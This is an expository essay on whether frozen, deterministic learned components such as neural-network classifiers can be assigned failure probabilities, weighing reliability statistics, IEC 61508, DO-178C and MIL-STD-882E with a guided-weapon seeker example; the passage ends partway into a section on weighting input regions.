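# Whether a deterministic learned component has a failure probability

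## Deterministic components, random inputs and what counts as a trial

Reliability engineering studies how often equipment fails, and usually expresses the results as probabilities. For example, a valve sticks on one demand in a thousand, or a pump breaks down a certain number of times in a million hours. Designers combine these numbers for all the parts of a system and check the result against a limit. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the limit for an aircraft failure with minor effects as one in a thousand per flight hour.

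Hardware wears out, and failure probabilities describe that well. But many systems now contain a learned component, a part such as a neural network whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Once developers freeze the component, it does not wear out, and it always gives the same output for the same input, so it repeats any error it makes on that input. Engineers disagree about whether such a component can have a failure probability. Those who think it can also disagree about whether the number describes the component, the inputs or the assessor's knowledge.

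### What a frozen component computes

A component can finish learning before the system enters service or continue learning during operation. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) calls these offline and online learning, and a frozen component comes from the offline kind. Training produces a large set of numbers, the weights. A frozen classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values in one camera frame, and combines it with the weights through a fixed series of multiplications, additions and other simple operations. This produces a score for each possible label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic", but the frozen classifier's arithmetic is fixed. Pai writes this arithmetic as a function $f$ from inputs to outputs, and concludes that an input that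 gets an incorrect response now will get the same incorrect response at any later time.

A controller turns sensor readings into commands, such as the angle of a steering fin, many times a second. It often keeps some memory between steps, for example a running estimate of a target's speed, so two identical readings can lead to different commands if the estimate has changed in between. This behaviour is still deterministic. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, call a continuously running program deterministic if its starting memory and the inputs so far fix its memory at every stage. Restarting the controller from the same state and replaying the same readings in the same order will produce the same commands.

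Two inputs are the same only if all their values match. Two photographs of one truck, taken a second apart, differ in thousands of pixel values, so they are different inputs, and a deterministic classifier can be right about one and wrong about the other.

A program running on a real computer does not always give the same output for the same input. Ladkin and colleagues list the conditions that must hold for it to do so. The hardware must have no intermittent faults. The software must have no race conditions, which are bugs where the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. No data may carry over from earlier runs, and no connected system, not even a clock, may change between runs. Some of these conditions are easier to meet in theory than others. For example, a clock reading can be counted as part of the input. A deterministic component, then, is one whose output depends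 only on its input and its starting internal state.

### Faults, errors and failures

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. The glossary in the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) defines a fault as a defect or flaw in a hardware or software component. An error is the manifestation of a fault, or a state liable to lead to a failure. A failure is the end of the component's ability to perform a required function.

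A classifier's weights might tie the label "truck" too closely to snow in the background. This flaw is the fault, and it does no harm until the classifier receives a snowy scene. The score for "truck" inside the network is then too high, which is the error. If this makes the output label wrong, the component has failed.

Other sources use the words differently. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, uses an older vocabulary in which a fault is the state an item enters once it has failed, so the failure comes before the fault. In machine-learning theory, an "error" is a distance between two functions, such as the function the designers want and the closest one their type of model can represent.

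The most important distinction in this dispute is between random hardware failures and systematic failures. It comes from IEC 61508, the main international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable control systems. The standard defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs "at a random time" and results from one or more of the ways hardware can degrade. For example, a solder joint may crack after months of vibration while the same joint in another unit lasts for years. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar can remove that cause, so replacing the unit with a new one of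 the same design doesn't help.

Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015), a separate entry under the same name, adds a practical test: someone can reproduce the failure by deliberately applying the same conditions. Passing the test doesn't prove that a failure is systematic, since some reproducible failures are not. A frozen classifier's wrong answers pass because the same image produces the same wrong label each time.

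A systematic failure can still look random from outside. Lundteigen and Rausand reproduce a diagram in which a fault already exists, a triggering condition occurs with probability $p$, and the failure follows if and only if that condition occurs. They remark that when the trigger is random, one can argue that the failure is random too. Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, makes the same observation about hardware. A device that cannot withstand the cold it was specified for will fail as soon as that cold arrives, and the time of failure is random because the device's surroundings vary randomly. Much of the disagreement about learned components is over whether $p$ is a property of the component or of its surroundings.

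### Trials, failure regions and rates

An assessor must define a trial before estimating a failure probability. Ladkin (2015), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, gives a definition for ordinary programs that applies directly to learned components. A trial is one complete use of the program, in which it starts in a stated initial state and receives an input, and the tester records whether the output matches what the specification requires.

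Counting failures requires a procedure for deciding whether a failure occurred, which can be an automatic check or a human review. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calls this procedure an oracle, a term from software testing. An oracle can miss failures or flag acceptable outputs, and the statistics below assume that it does neither.

The failure probability depends on what we choose to count as one trial. Pai describes a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a "No Entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in each camera image, and a further step examines 12 images together and confirms a sign if enough of them contain a detection. A single miss is a failure if a trial is one image, but it may not matter if a trial is one approach to a sign. For a weapon, a trial could similarly be one video frame, one target or one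 flight. Converting between a failure rate per image and a failure rate per approach requires assumptions about how misses within an approach depend on one another.

With the trial settled, two more definitions are needed. The failure region is the set of inputs on which the component gives a wrong output. The input distribution records how often each kind of input occurs in a stated use; reliability engineers call it the operational profile. The per-trial failure rate $p$ combines the two:

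$$p=\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq g(x)]\,\Pr(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the component's output for input $x$ and $g(x)$ is the correct output. The term $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree, and $\Pr(x)$ is the probability of $x$ under the input distribution. The formula adds up the probabilities of all the inputs in the failure region. Pai and Zhao both give it, apart from differences in notation. Pai interprets the result as the share of wrong responses in an endless sequence of inputs, while Zhao calls it the probability of failure on demand, a term from industrial safety systems that sit idle until they are needed. The rate depends on how often inputs from the failure region occur as well as on the region's size, so a small region whose inputs occur every day can contribute more than a large one whose inputs almost never occur.

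### The Bernoulli process and failure-free testing

Nobody knows the failure region of a real classifier in full, so assessors estimate its failure rate from tests. The standard model is the Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials that each end in success or failure, with the same probability of failure every time. "Independent" means the outcome of one trial does not change the probability of failure in another.

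The textbook picture is an urn of white and black balls. Someone draws a ball blindly, notes its colour, then puts it back and stirs, so that the mixture is the same for the next draw. Ladkin shows how to turn a program's history into such an urn. Each run adds a ball labelled with its input, white if the run succeeded and black if it failed. An input that occurred often gets many balls, so the urn reproduces the input distribution. Because the program is deterministic, balls with the same input always have the same colour, and the only randomness is in which ball is drawn.

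Tests form a Bernoulli process only if the tester draws each input independently from the same distribution, resets the component to the same starting state each time, and detects every failure. By 2015, according to Ladkin, software engineers had been developing this approach for over forty years and had used it on protection systems in British nuclear power plants. Some engineers deny that the approach fits software at all. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for learned components, applies it more narrowly. It divides operating conditions into situations, such as rain with high wind at night, and assumes a roughly constant failure rate only within each one.

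The model gives a simple rule for tests that end without a failure. Suppose the true rate is $p$. Each trial succeeds with probability $1-p$, and since the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. If the true rate were higher than $p$, so long a clean run would be less likely still. A tester who wants to claim "the rate is below $p$" therefore picks a small number $a$ and runs enough trials that

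$$(1-p)^n \le a$$

If the claim is false, the chance that all $n$ trials succeed is at most $a$. Statisticians therefore say that $n$ successes support the claim with confidence $1-a$. This does not mean that the claim has a probability of $1-a$ of being true.

Solving for $n$ gives $n \ge \ln a/\ln(1-p)$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, so $n$ is about $\ln(1/a)/p$. For 95% confidence, $a$ is 0.05 and $\ln 20$ is about 3.0, which gives the rule of thumb of $3/p$ trials. For 99%, it is $4.6/p$. A table in part 7 of IEC 61508, which Ladkin reprints, contains the same multiples. At 95% confidence, 3,000 failure-free demands are needed to support a failure rate below one in a thousand, and 30,000 for one in ten thousand. For equipment that runs continuously, the table uses hours instead of demands, and a rate below $10^{-8}$ per hour takes 300 million failure-free hours,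 or about 34,000 years for a single unit.

If a trial fails, the formula no longer applies. A tester who planned from the start to allow one failure would need about $4.7/p$ trials for the same 95% confidence.

The table works for any input distribution, because the calculation depends only on the share of black balls in the urn, whatever is written on them. The resulting claim still concerns only the distribution that the tests came from. A program may also use internal memory within a run, as long as every run begins from the same state. Ladkin wrote partly to answer a reliability expert who held that the table works only when all inputs are equally likely, and only for programs that use no internal memory.

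### An example with 1,000 scenes

A guided weapon's seeker is the sensor and software in its nose that find the target. As an invented example, suppose a seeker contains a frozen classifier that meets 1,000 types of scene in its intended use, all equally frequent. It always labels 996 of these types correctly and always mislabels the other 4. Each trial is one scene, and the classifier restarts from the same state every time.

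The failure region consists of the 4 scene types. Each occurs with probability 0.001, so the per-trial failure rate is $4\times 0.001 = 0.004$. To support a claim of "below 0.004" at 95% confidence, a tester would need $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.996$, or about 748, independent trials without a failure, which is close to the 750 given by the rule of thumb.

This classifier should not pass, since its failure rate is exactly 0.004, not below it. In 748 random trials it would fail about three times on average, and its chance of having no failures is just under the 5% that the rule allows. The rule also makes true claims hard to support. This classifier's rate is below 0.005, and supporting that claim takes 598 trials without a failure, but the classifier would achieve this only about 9% of the time. Failure-free testing works well only when the real rate is well below the claimed one.

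Someone with a list of the 4 bad scene types could predict the result of every trial as soon as they knew the scene. The classifier always fails on those 4 types and never fails on any other, so there is no scene on which it fails 0.4% of the time. Nothing in the component is random, yet the example still has a failure rate, which correctly predicts about 4 failures in every thousand random scenes.

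Engineers have given three answers to this puzzle. The first is that the classifier has no failure probability, because its failures are systematic and failure probabilities describe random hardware failures. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) takes this view of software in general. The second is that 0.004 is a real frequency, but a property of the classifier and its stream of scenes together. The third is that 0.004 is a degree of belief. It expresses how strongly an assessor should expect a failure without knowing the 4 bad scene types or which scene will come next.

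## The case that software has no failure probability

An engineer with a list of the 4 bad scene types would have little use for the figure of 0.004. They would try to correct the classifier on those scenes, and if they succeeded, the failures would stop. Engineers who deny that software has a failure probability mainly argue that a flaw in a program is a mistake, so the right response is to find and remove it rather than set a limit on how often it may cause harm.

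Daniels and Tudor (2022) make this case in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They agree that failure statistics work well for hardware. Mechanical parts corrode, suffer fatigue and vary slightly from one unit to the next. Engineers understand these mechanisms and know how likely each one is, so they can predict a machine's reliability from that of its parts. Software has no such mechanisms, and each flaw is either in the program or not. Daniels and Tudor would tell a mechanical engineer who asks for a software component's reliability that it is either 1 or 0, though they admit that this answer tends not to satisfy the person asking.

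A failure budget can also do harm. Suppose the seeker is allowed one failure in a hundred scenes, and its classifier always fails on four of a thousand types of scene. The project has met its target and can stop looking for flaws, even though further work might have found those four types. A unit that spends the winter in one of those types of scene will see a failure every time, whatever the average failure rate is.

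Daniels and Tudor also make a technical argument against modelling software execution as a Bernoulli process. They accept that each run of a program either succeeds or fails, but they reject the assumption that the probability of success is the same on every run, and they give several examples where it isn't. Ladkin (2022) goes through these examples in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*. His general answer is that they break the model's rules, so they show only that people can misuse it.

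### A counter that fails on run 65,536

A 16-bit counter can hold whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. In Daniels and Tudor's example, a program adds 1 to such a counter on each run and gives a wrong output when the counter goes back to zero. The program works 65,535 times in a row. A tester who applied the $3/p$ rule to those clean runs would claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1 in 22,000, even though the next run is certain to fail.

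Ladkin replies that the example never defines a trial. The counter is part of the program's starting state, so each run starts in a different state. The runs also depend on one another, because earlier runs pushed the counter to its limit. Clearing the memory before every run removes the problem. He describes a simplified version of the device that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. It monitors one input line, and if the signal stays high for a set time, it must issue a shutdown command. After each command it resets all its memory to zero, so it is in the same state at every demand. British regulations require statistical evaluation of such systems.

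To show what goes wrong without a defined trial, Ladkin asks for the probability that a healthy 60-year-old man dies while taking two steps forward. It is close to 100% if he is standing on the parapet of a 50-storey building, and tiny if he is in his garden. The question has a useful answer only after someone says where he is standing.

This reply answers the example as Daniels and Tudor state it. However, a reset before each test helps only if the component also starts from that state in real use and the tests last as long as real use does. Suppose a seeker counts camera frames in a 16-bit counter at 30 frames a second, so the counter overflows after about 36 minutes. If every test flight lasts 20 minutes, no test will reveal the flaw, even though the software resets before each flight. The model still works if one trial is a whole flight and the flight's length is part of the input, but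 the tester has to think to include long flights. Equipment that runs for months without a restart is harder to test this way because each trial would take months.

### Leap days, unknown inputs and hidden modes

The next example is a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will run without failure for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fail the next day. Daniels and Tudor argue that four years of faultless operation would have made everyone highly confident in it.

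Ladkin doubts that anyone could justify that confidence. The program's behaviour depends on the date, so the date is an input. No future date can appear in a record of past operation, so the record contains no evidence about future inputs. He also points out that a Bernoulli process describes separate trials, not hours of operation. Continuous operation needs a different model, such as a Poisson process, in which failures occur at random moments. In practice, engineers try to split a date-dependent program in two, analysing the part that depends on the date and using statistics for the rest.

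He is right, but his answer means that the statistics apply only to inputs like those already observed, and the calculation does not detect when the inputs change. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where a small change in the input distribution from Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on the software. A classifier that isn't given the date is still affected by the seasons, because they change what its camera records. If all the tests take place between April and October, snow is outside the test record, just as the leap day was.

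A program may also depend on something that nobody knows is an input. Ladkin accepts that this is a real problem and gives an example. Experimenters jammed GPS signals in part of the North Sea and took a ship through the area. The ship's radar stopped working, among other things. Its manufacturer said that the radar did not use GPS, but one small component turned out to use GPS signals for timing. Years of operation with a good signal would not have revealed this. Ladkin answers that developers of safety-critical systems must know exactly what goes into them, and should generally not build on library functions that nobody has analysed. That is good advice, but it doesn't refute the objection, because a statistical claim about software can still be wrong if the assessor's list of inputs is incomplete.

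Only the pixel values can affect a frozen image classifier's output, as long as the conditions for deterministic behaviour hold. The camera and the software that prepares each image may still have hidden dependencies.

Daniels and Tudor also worry about hidden modes. A program may have a debugging mode that it should never enter in service, or a secret feature such as the flight simulator in Excel 97, which opened after a particular series of keystrokes. An attacker could also plant a feature that stays inactive for years until certain conditions occur. Ladkin sees no difficulty if the trigger occurs at random in normal use, because the resulting failures count towards the failure rate like any others. He concedes that modelling becomes difficult if the trigger does not occur at random. This matters for weapons because an opponent who discovers which scenes defeat a seeker can create them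 deliberately, and their frequency in testing then does not predict their frequency in use.

### Clustered defects and repairs

Defects tend to cluster. Daniels and Tudor cite a study of a numerical software library in which about 80% of the components had no defects. If a program has ten components and ten defects, two of the components most likely contain all ten. A tester who finds one defect should therefore change strategy and search the same component for more.

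Ladkin does not see what this has to do with the Bernoulli process, and the formula for the failure rate supports him, since it does not depend on where the flaws are in the program. But clustering is a good reason to investigate a failure as well as count it, because a classifier that mislabels one snowy scene may well mislabel others.

Repairs also make a program's past record a weaker guide to its future reliability. Daniels and Tudor compare two programs that have each run for 10,000 hours. One never failed. The other failed ten times, and its developers fixed the defect each time. Neither has any known defects now, but only the first has a record that supports confidence in the next 10,000 hours. The second probably contains more undiscovered defects. Any change to a program also restarts the count of failure-free hours, unless someone can show that the old results still apply. Ladkin's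 reply does not challenge these limits.

Corrections are especially awkward for a neural network. A programmer who corrects one line of ordinary code can sometimes argue that the rest of the program behaves as before. Retraining a classifier on snowy scenes may change any of its weights, so it can introduce errors on scenes that the old version labelled correctly, and the earlier test results no longer apply. But this also weakens the case for finding and removing flaws, because nobody can identify the part of the network that contains a flaw and remove it without affecting the rest.

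### Whether a classifier counts as stateless

Daniels and Tudor concede that the probability of success might be constant for some software, such as a safety interlock written in pure logic with no state. An interlock prevents an action unless certain conditions hold. For example, it might keep a warhead unarmed until the weapon has left its launcher.

A feedforward classifier is a network in which numbers pass once from input to output, leaving nothing behind for the next run. Once frozen, it is stateless like the interlock, so it would give the 65,536th image the same output if that image came first. The counter objection therefore does not apply to it, and anyone who accepts the model for the interlock has no reason to reject it for the classifier because of state.

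Some of the other objections remain. Without state, earlier runs can't influence later ones, but the probability of failure can still change if the scenes change. And much of the software around a classifier does keep state, such as the step in Pai's sign detector that combines 12 images. The concession therefore applies to a single image, and to a whole flight only if every flight starts from the same state and counts as one trial.

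The classifier also has far more possible inputs than the interlock. An interlock with four on-off inputs has 16 possible input combinations, so an engineer can check them all in an afternoon and doesn't need a failure rate. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has about $10^{24{,}082}$ possible versions, and nobody can check more than a tiny fraction of them. So Daniels and Tudor allow statistics in a case where engineers can easily do without them. The classifier meets the same condition, and the alternatives to statistics are much weaker there.

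### Formal proof and better requirements

Daniels and Tudor instead propose formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification. A proof can cover every possible input, including the leap day, if its assumptions about the environment are correct. They recommend proof wherever it is feasible, with testing and simulation to back it up.

Their evidence includes a 2018 trial at Warwick University. Researchers planted 48 errors in the requirements and designs of six automotive functions, and different people then searched for them by human review, with a commercial tool, or with a formal tool called Modelworks. Modelworks is made by D-RisQ, where Tudor works. All three methods found all 48 errors. Modelworks also found a 49th that nobody had planted, and in one case it cut the time from 52 hours to 10. The trial is therefore better evidence that proof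 saves time than that it catches more errors.

Daniels and Tudor consider requirements the weakest part of aviation software. In the accidents they discuss, the software did what its requirements specified, and the requirements were unsafe. In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, partly because a requirement delayed the ground spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the requirements caused the software to push the nose fully down after a sensor failed. This is one of their strongest points against failure rates, because a tester who compared these programs with their specifications would have recorded each run as a success.

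They also point out that in nearly 30 years, no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed under the main aviation standard failed to implement its requirements correctly. This is good evidence for the standard, but here they infer future safety from past operation, which they distrust when someone does it for a single program. They are still relying on a count of failures, although it covers a whole method of development.

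Proving a learned component correct is harder because a proof needs a specification. Developers often use a neural network because nobody can write down, in terms of pixel values, what makes something a truck. They can prove narrower properties, such as that a small change in brightness will not change the label of a particular image, but such a proof does not show that the label was right.

The advice to look for flaws still applies. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), from a US research centre for systems engineering, recommends that testers go beyond fixed performance measures and try to disprove safety assumptions. One method it recommends, falsification, uses an optimisation algorithm to search for inputs that make the system fail. If such a search found the 4 bad scene types, developers could retrain the classifier or forbid its use in those scenes. But the search would not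 show how often those scenes occur, which a commander would also want to know.

### How aviation standards avoid a number

Some safety standards have long omitted failure rates for software. The main one for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Developers assign each piece of software a level based on how serious the consequences of its failure could be, and the level determines how much review and testing the software needs. Daniels and Tudor quote the standard's warning that meeting a level's requirements does not give the software a failure rate. Safety assessors therefore must not treat levels as they treat hardware failure rates.

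DO-178C also gives no guidance on models that predict reliability from development data, such as how quickly testers find defects. Its stated reason is that the methods available at the time "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". This is weaker than the claim that software has no failure probability, because it is a judgement about the methods of 2011 that better methods could overturn.

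EUROCAE, the European counterpart of RTCA, and SAE International, an engineering standards body, are writing a separate aviation standard for machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft, which it describes as a process standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use AI. This description suggests that the standard will, like DO-178C, regulate how developers work. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The work programme of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the group responsible for AI, sets a target of June 2027 for two companion documents, one with supporting information and one on reinforcement learning.

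In a recent report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues also rely on argument. Their example is an AI system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. They assess it against a short set of general properties that any approved system should have, and support each conclusion with stated premises. A measured failure rate could be one of those premises, but the method doesn't make the whole case depend on it.

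### A weapon function under MIL-STD-882E

The US Department of Defense's standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), assesses most hazards by combining the severity of a possible accident with its probability. Section 4.4 makes an exception for software. It describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out using historical data because most software is specific to its application. Assessors therefore consider how much control the software has over dangerous hardware. The standard defines software to include computer data as well as instructions, so the definition covers the weights of a neural network.

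Software falls into five control categories. In category 1, autonomous, the software controls something dangerous and nothing else has a chance to detect a mistake and intervene. In category 2, semi-autonomous, an independent safety mechanism has time to act, or the software alerts an operator who must act immediately. Category 3, redundant fault tolerant, covers software that issues commands someone or something else must complete, or that supplies critical information, with several independent safeguards in either case. Category 4 software only informs an operator's decisions, and no accident follows if the operator does nothing. Category 5 software has no effect on safety.

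The assessor combines the category with the severity of the worst credible accident to get a software criticality index from 1 to 5:

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

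The index sets the level of rigour, meaning the analysis and testing the software must go through. Index 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 drops the design analysis too. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires none of this.

Suppose a seeker arms its warhead as soon as its classifier recognises a target. Whitford (2015), in *MIL-STD-882E Software System Safety Tutorial*, lists "arm the warhead" among its examples of software functions that affect safety. The assessor first lists the ways the function can fail. One is inadvertent operation, such as arming over a bus that the classifier has labelled a truck. This could kill people, so the severity is catastrophic, as Whitford finds it usually is for weapon software. No person or device can step in, so the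 control category is 1. For this combination the table gives an index of 1, so the developers must complete the full set of tasks. If they leave any out, they must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk.

If the designers add an independent device that can detect a mistake and stop the arming, the control category becomes 2, but the index is still 1. To reach index 2, they need category 3, which they could achieve by, for example, requiring a person to complete the command and adding redundant safeguards. Whitford advises developers who claim category 3 to document how the safeguards control each type of failure.

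The classifier's error rate does not affect the index. A classifier that fails on 4 scenes in a thousand gets the same index as one that fails on 400. The table sets the amount of work to do, and the standard states that the table is not an assessment of risk. For the risk that remains after that work, an optional appendix gives example criteria based on how many independent safeguards stand between a software defect and a catastrophe. The risk is high with no safeguards, serious with one, medium with two and low with three.

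According to the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a safety programme will probably fall short if the contract does not list the developer's required tasks. But many of these tasks are based on the assumption that people wrote the software's behaviour line by line. The code that runs a frozen network consists mostly of repeated multiplications and additions, so even a perfect review of it would not reveal that the weights associate trucks with snow.

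Some people who use the standard have noticed that learned software is different. In a presentation on AI and system safety, NAVAIR (2021), the US Navy's command for aircraft and their weapons, said that expectations for an AI system, unlike those for traditional code, need to define how likely the system is to succeed.

The standard has barely changed in this respect. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists a revision of 27 September 2023 as the current version. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, explain that this revision dealt with harm to civilians and report that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A successor, MIL-STD-882F, was still a proposal at the time.

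### Setting software failure to 1

Engineers often need to combine software with hardware in one calculation, such as a fault tree. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event, like an accidental launch, and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers assign a probability to each basic failure, and if several independent failures must all happen to cause the event, they multiply the probabilities. To include software in this calculation, they have to assign it a probability too, even if nobody knows what it should be.

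The Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) gives the traditional, cautious answer that the engineer must set the probability of a software error to 1 unless some analysis supports a lower value. This means that the engineer gives the software no credit for working, not that the software always fails. The rest of the system therefore has to provide all the safety.

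For the examples in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, Smith (2018) assumed that a hardware safeguard fails one time in 10,000 and an operator one time in 1,000. If software failure has a probability of 1 and two independent hardware safeguards must also fail, the probability of the accident is $1\times10^{-4}\times10^{-4}=10^{-8}$. If the only safeguard is an operator who must respond to a warning, it is $10^{-3}$. If the software acts alone, it is 1.

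Smith also built a more realistic tree for the accidental launch of an imaginary weapon. With the probability of software failure set to 1, the probability of a launch was about one in a million. With software failure set to 0.1, it fell to about four in a trillion. A tenfold change in one assumption made the weapon look more than 200,000 times safer. This can happen only if the tree multiplies several software failures together, as though they were independent. The example makes a good case for using 1, because it shows how much an unsupported guess can distort the result.

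The rule is less useful when the software has no backup. For the seeker that arms its own warhead, the fault tree puts the probability of arming over the wrong object at 1, however good the classifier is. This is a sound reason to add a safeguard, but if the designers can't add one, they can't use the calculation to choose between a good classifier and a bad one.

The Department of Defense handbook allows software failure probabilities below 1 if sound engineering and statistical evidence supports them. It reports that some programmes assign a weight to each completed safety task and lower the probability accordingly, though it states that the discipline is not mature. A code review reduces the chance of a flaw, but calculating by how much would require data on how often reviewed software fails. MIL-STD-882E rejects such historical data as a basis for failure probabilities.

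The same handbook also gives a reason for caution that differs from Daniels and Tudor's. It explains that software fails when certain conditions occur, so predicting its reliability means predicting when those conditions will occur, which engineers usually can't do accurately. On this view, software can have a failure probability, but engineers rarely know enough to calculate it.

### Why IEC 61508 allows statistics

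IEC 61508 classifies software flaws as systematic, but it still lets engineers evaluate software statistically. It grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels, each with a range of acceptable failure probabilities. Part 3 recommends probabilistic testing of software, most strongly for level 4, the highest. Annex D of part 7 includes a table of failure-free trials for software that already exists. At 95% confidence, level 4 requires 300,000 failure-free demands, or 3 billion failure-free hours for equipment that runs continuously.

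The annex is guidance, not a requirement, and it comes with conditions. Daniels and Tudor agree with Ladkin that engineers cannot simply look up a number in the table and apply it to their software. Ladkin adds that consultants often tell stories about clients who want to do that.

These rules also predate the current wave of machine learning. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) still cites the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, along with a separate technical report on AI and functional safety that the international standards bodies published in 2024.

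Ladkin's best argument for keeping statistics is a case he calls Michael's Problem, after a colleague. Michael's company makes sensors for chemical plants and other industrial sites. Its software has not caused a failure in decades, but it is older than the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, so the company did not develop it under that edition's rules. As Ladkin reads the standard, the company is not allowed to use the software in a new safety-critical application. It would have to rewrite the software under the approved process and install the new version in the same hardware. This would replace a program that has decades of successful use with one that has almost none and might contain new bugs.

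Someone who rejects all statistical evidence cannot give the old software credit for its record. But the record is relevant only if the company reliably noticed and logged failures, and if the sensors in the new plant will produce the same kinds of readings as those in the old plants did.

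## The case that the failure rate belongs to the component and its inputs together

Whether the old sensors' record counts in a new plant depends on the readings there. Likewise, the second answer to the puzzle holds that a failure rate describes a program together with a stream of inputs, and that the rate carries over to a new place only if the stream does.

Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, accept that software failures are systematic but find the word misleading, because it describes only how a fault turns into a failure. They argue that users want to know when failures will happen, and that this depends on which inputs arrive. Nobody can predict when the next failing input will arrive, so the sequence of successes and failures is random even though the software's response to each input is fixed.

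In an earlier essay, *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (1996), Littlewood says that assessors don't know which inputs make the program fail or which inputs it will receive. Littlewood and Strigini remark that anyone who knew the failing inputs could fix the faults. But retraining carries its own risks, so a developer who knew the 4 bad scene types might field the classifier anyway. Its failures would still be unpredictable because nobody would know which scene was coming next.

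In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA begin much as Daniels and Tudor do. They write that software is either correct or incorrect, and that to that extent its reliability is meaningless. But they add that software gets its inputs from an environment that varies at random, so its errors also occur at random. Daniels and Tudor leave out this second step when they say that a program's reliability is 1 or 0.

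### One classifier, two failure rates

The formula for the per-trial failure rate combines whether the component gets each input wrong with how probable that input is. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) stress in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that whether the component gets an input wrong depends only on the input, which is what they mean by calling software failures systematic. Training determines which inputs the component gets wrong, but how often those inputs occur depends on where people use it.

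In the original example, the failure rate is 0.004. If the same seeker is used in a colder region, where the 4 bad scene types make up 5% of encounters, the rate is 0.05. The weights are unchanged, and the classifier gives every scene the same label as before, but its chance of processing 100 random scenes without a failure falls from about 67% to about 0.6%.

The component's weights determine which inputs it fails on, but its failure rate also depends on how often those inputs occur. The rate can be anywhere from 0, if they never occur, to 1, if no other inputs do.

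Engineers often leave out the inputs when they talk about reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) admits that people speak loosely of the reliability of a product when they mean the product in a particular environment, and notes that an operating system's reliability can differ greatly from one site to another. The title of Zhao's 2026 paper on language models expresses the same idea by calling reliability "user-specific".

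Ladkin and Littlewood say the new inputs must have the same distribution as the old ones, not just a similar one. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode. If the inputs that trigger this mode are missing from the supplier's records but occasionally occur in a new application, the software will fail there, even though the new inputs otherwise match the old ones exactly.

If a component restarts in the same state each time, the formula implies that its failure rate cannot change by more than the share of probability that has moved from some inputs to others. For example, if 1% of encounters are of a new kind, the rate rises by at most 0.01. That increase is probably tolerable when the rate must stay below 1 in 20, but when it must stay below 1 in 10,000, the rate could be 100 times the limit. "Identical" is therefore stricter than necessary for modest claims but close to right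 for very demanding ones.

It is also hard to show that two distributions of images match at all. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss an operating system for which everything that arrives between start-up and shutdown counts as a single input. Few such inputs will recur, and they don't see how anyone could show that future inputs will have the same distribution. Camera images also almost never repeat pixel for pixel. A tester can only argue that the same process generates the images in testing and in use, with the same terrain, seasons, camera and flight paths. The evidence for that has to come from studying the place of use, because testing the classifier cannot supply it.

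### Weighting regions of inputs

Methods based on this idea go back to the 1970s. Thayer, Lipow and Nelson published a report, *Software reliability study* (1976), at the American defence contractor TRW, and followed it with a book, *Software reliability* (1978). *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation* (Farr, 1983) describes Nelson's model, in which a program should compute one function of its inputs but, because of its flaws, computes a slightly different one.

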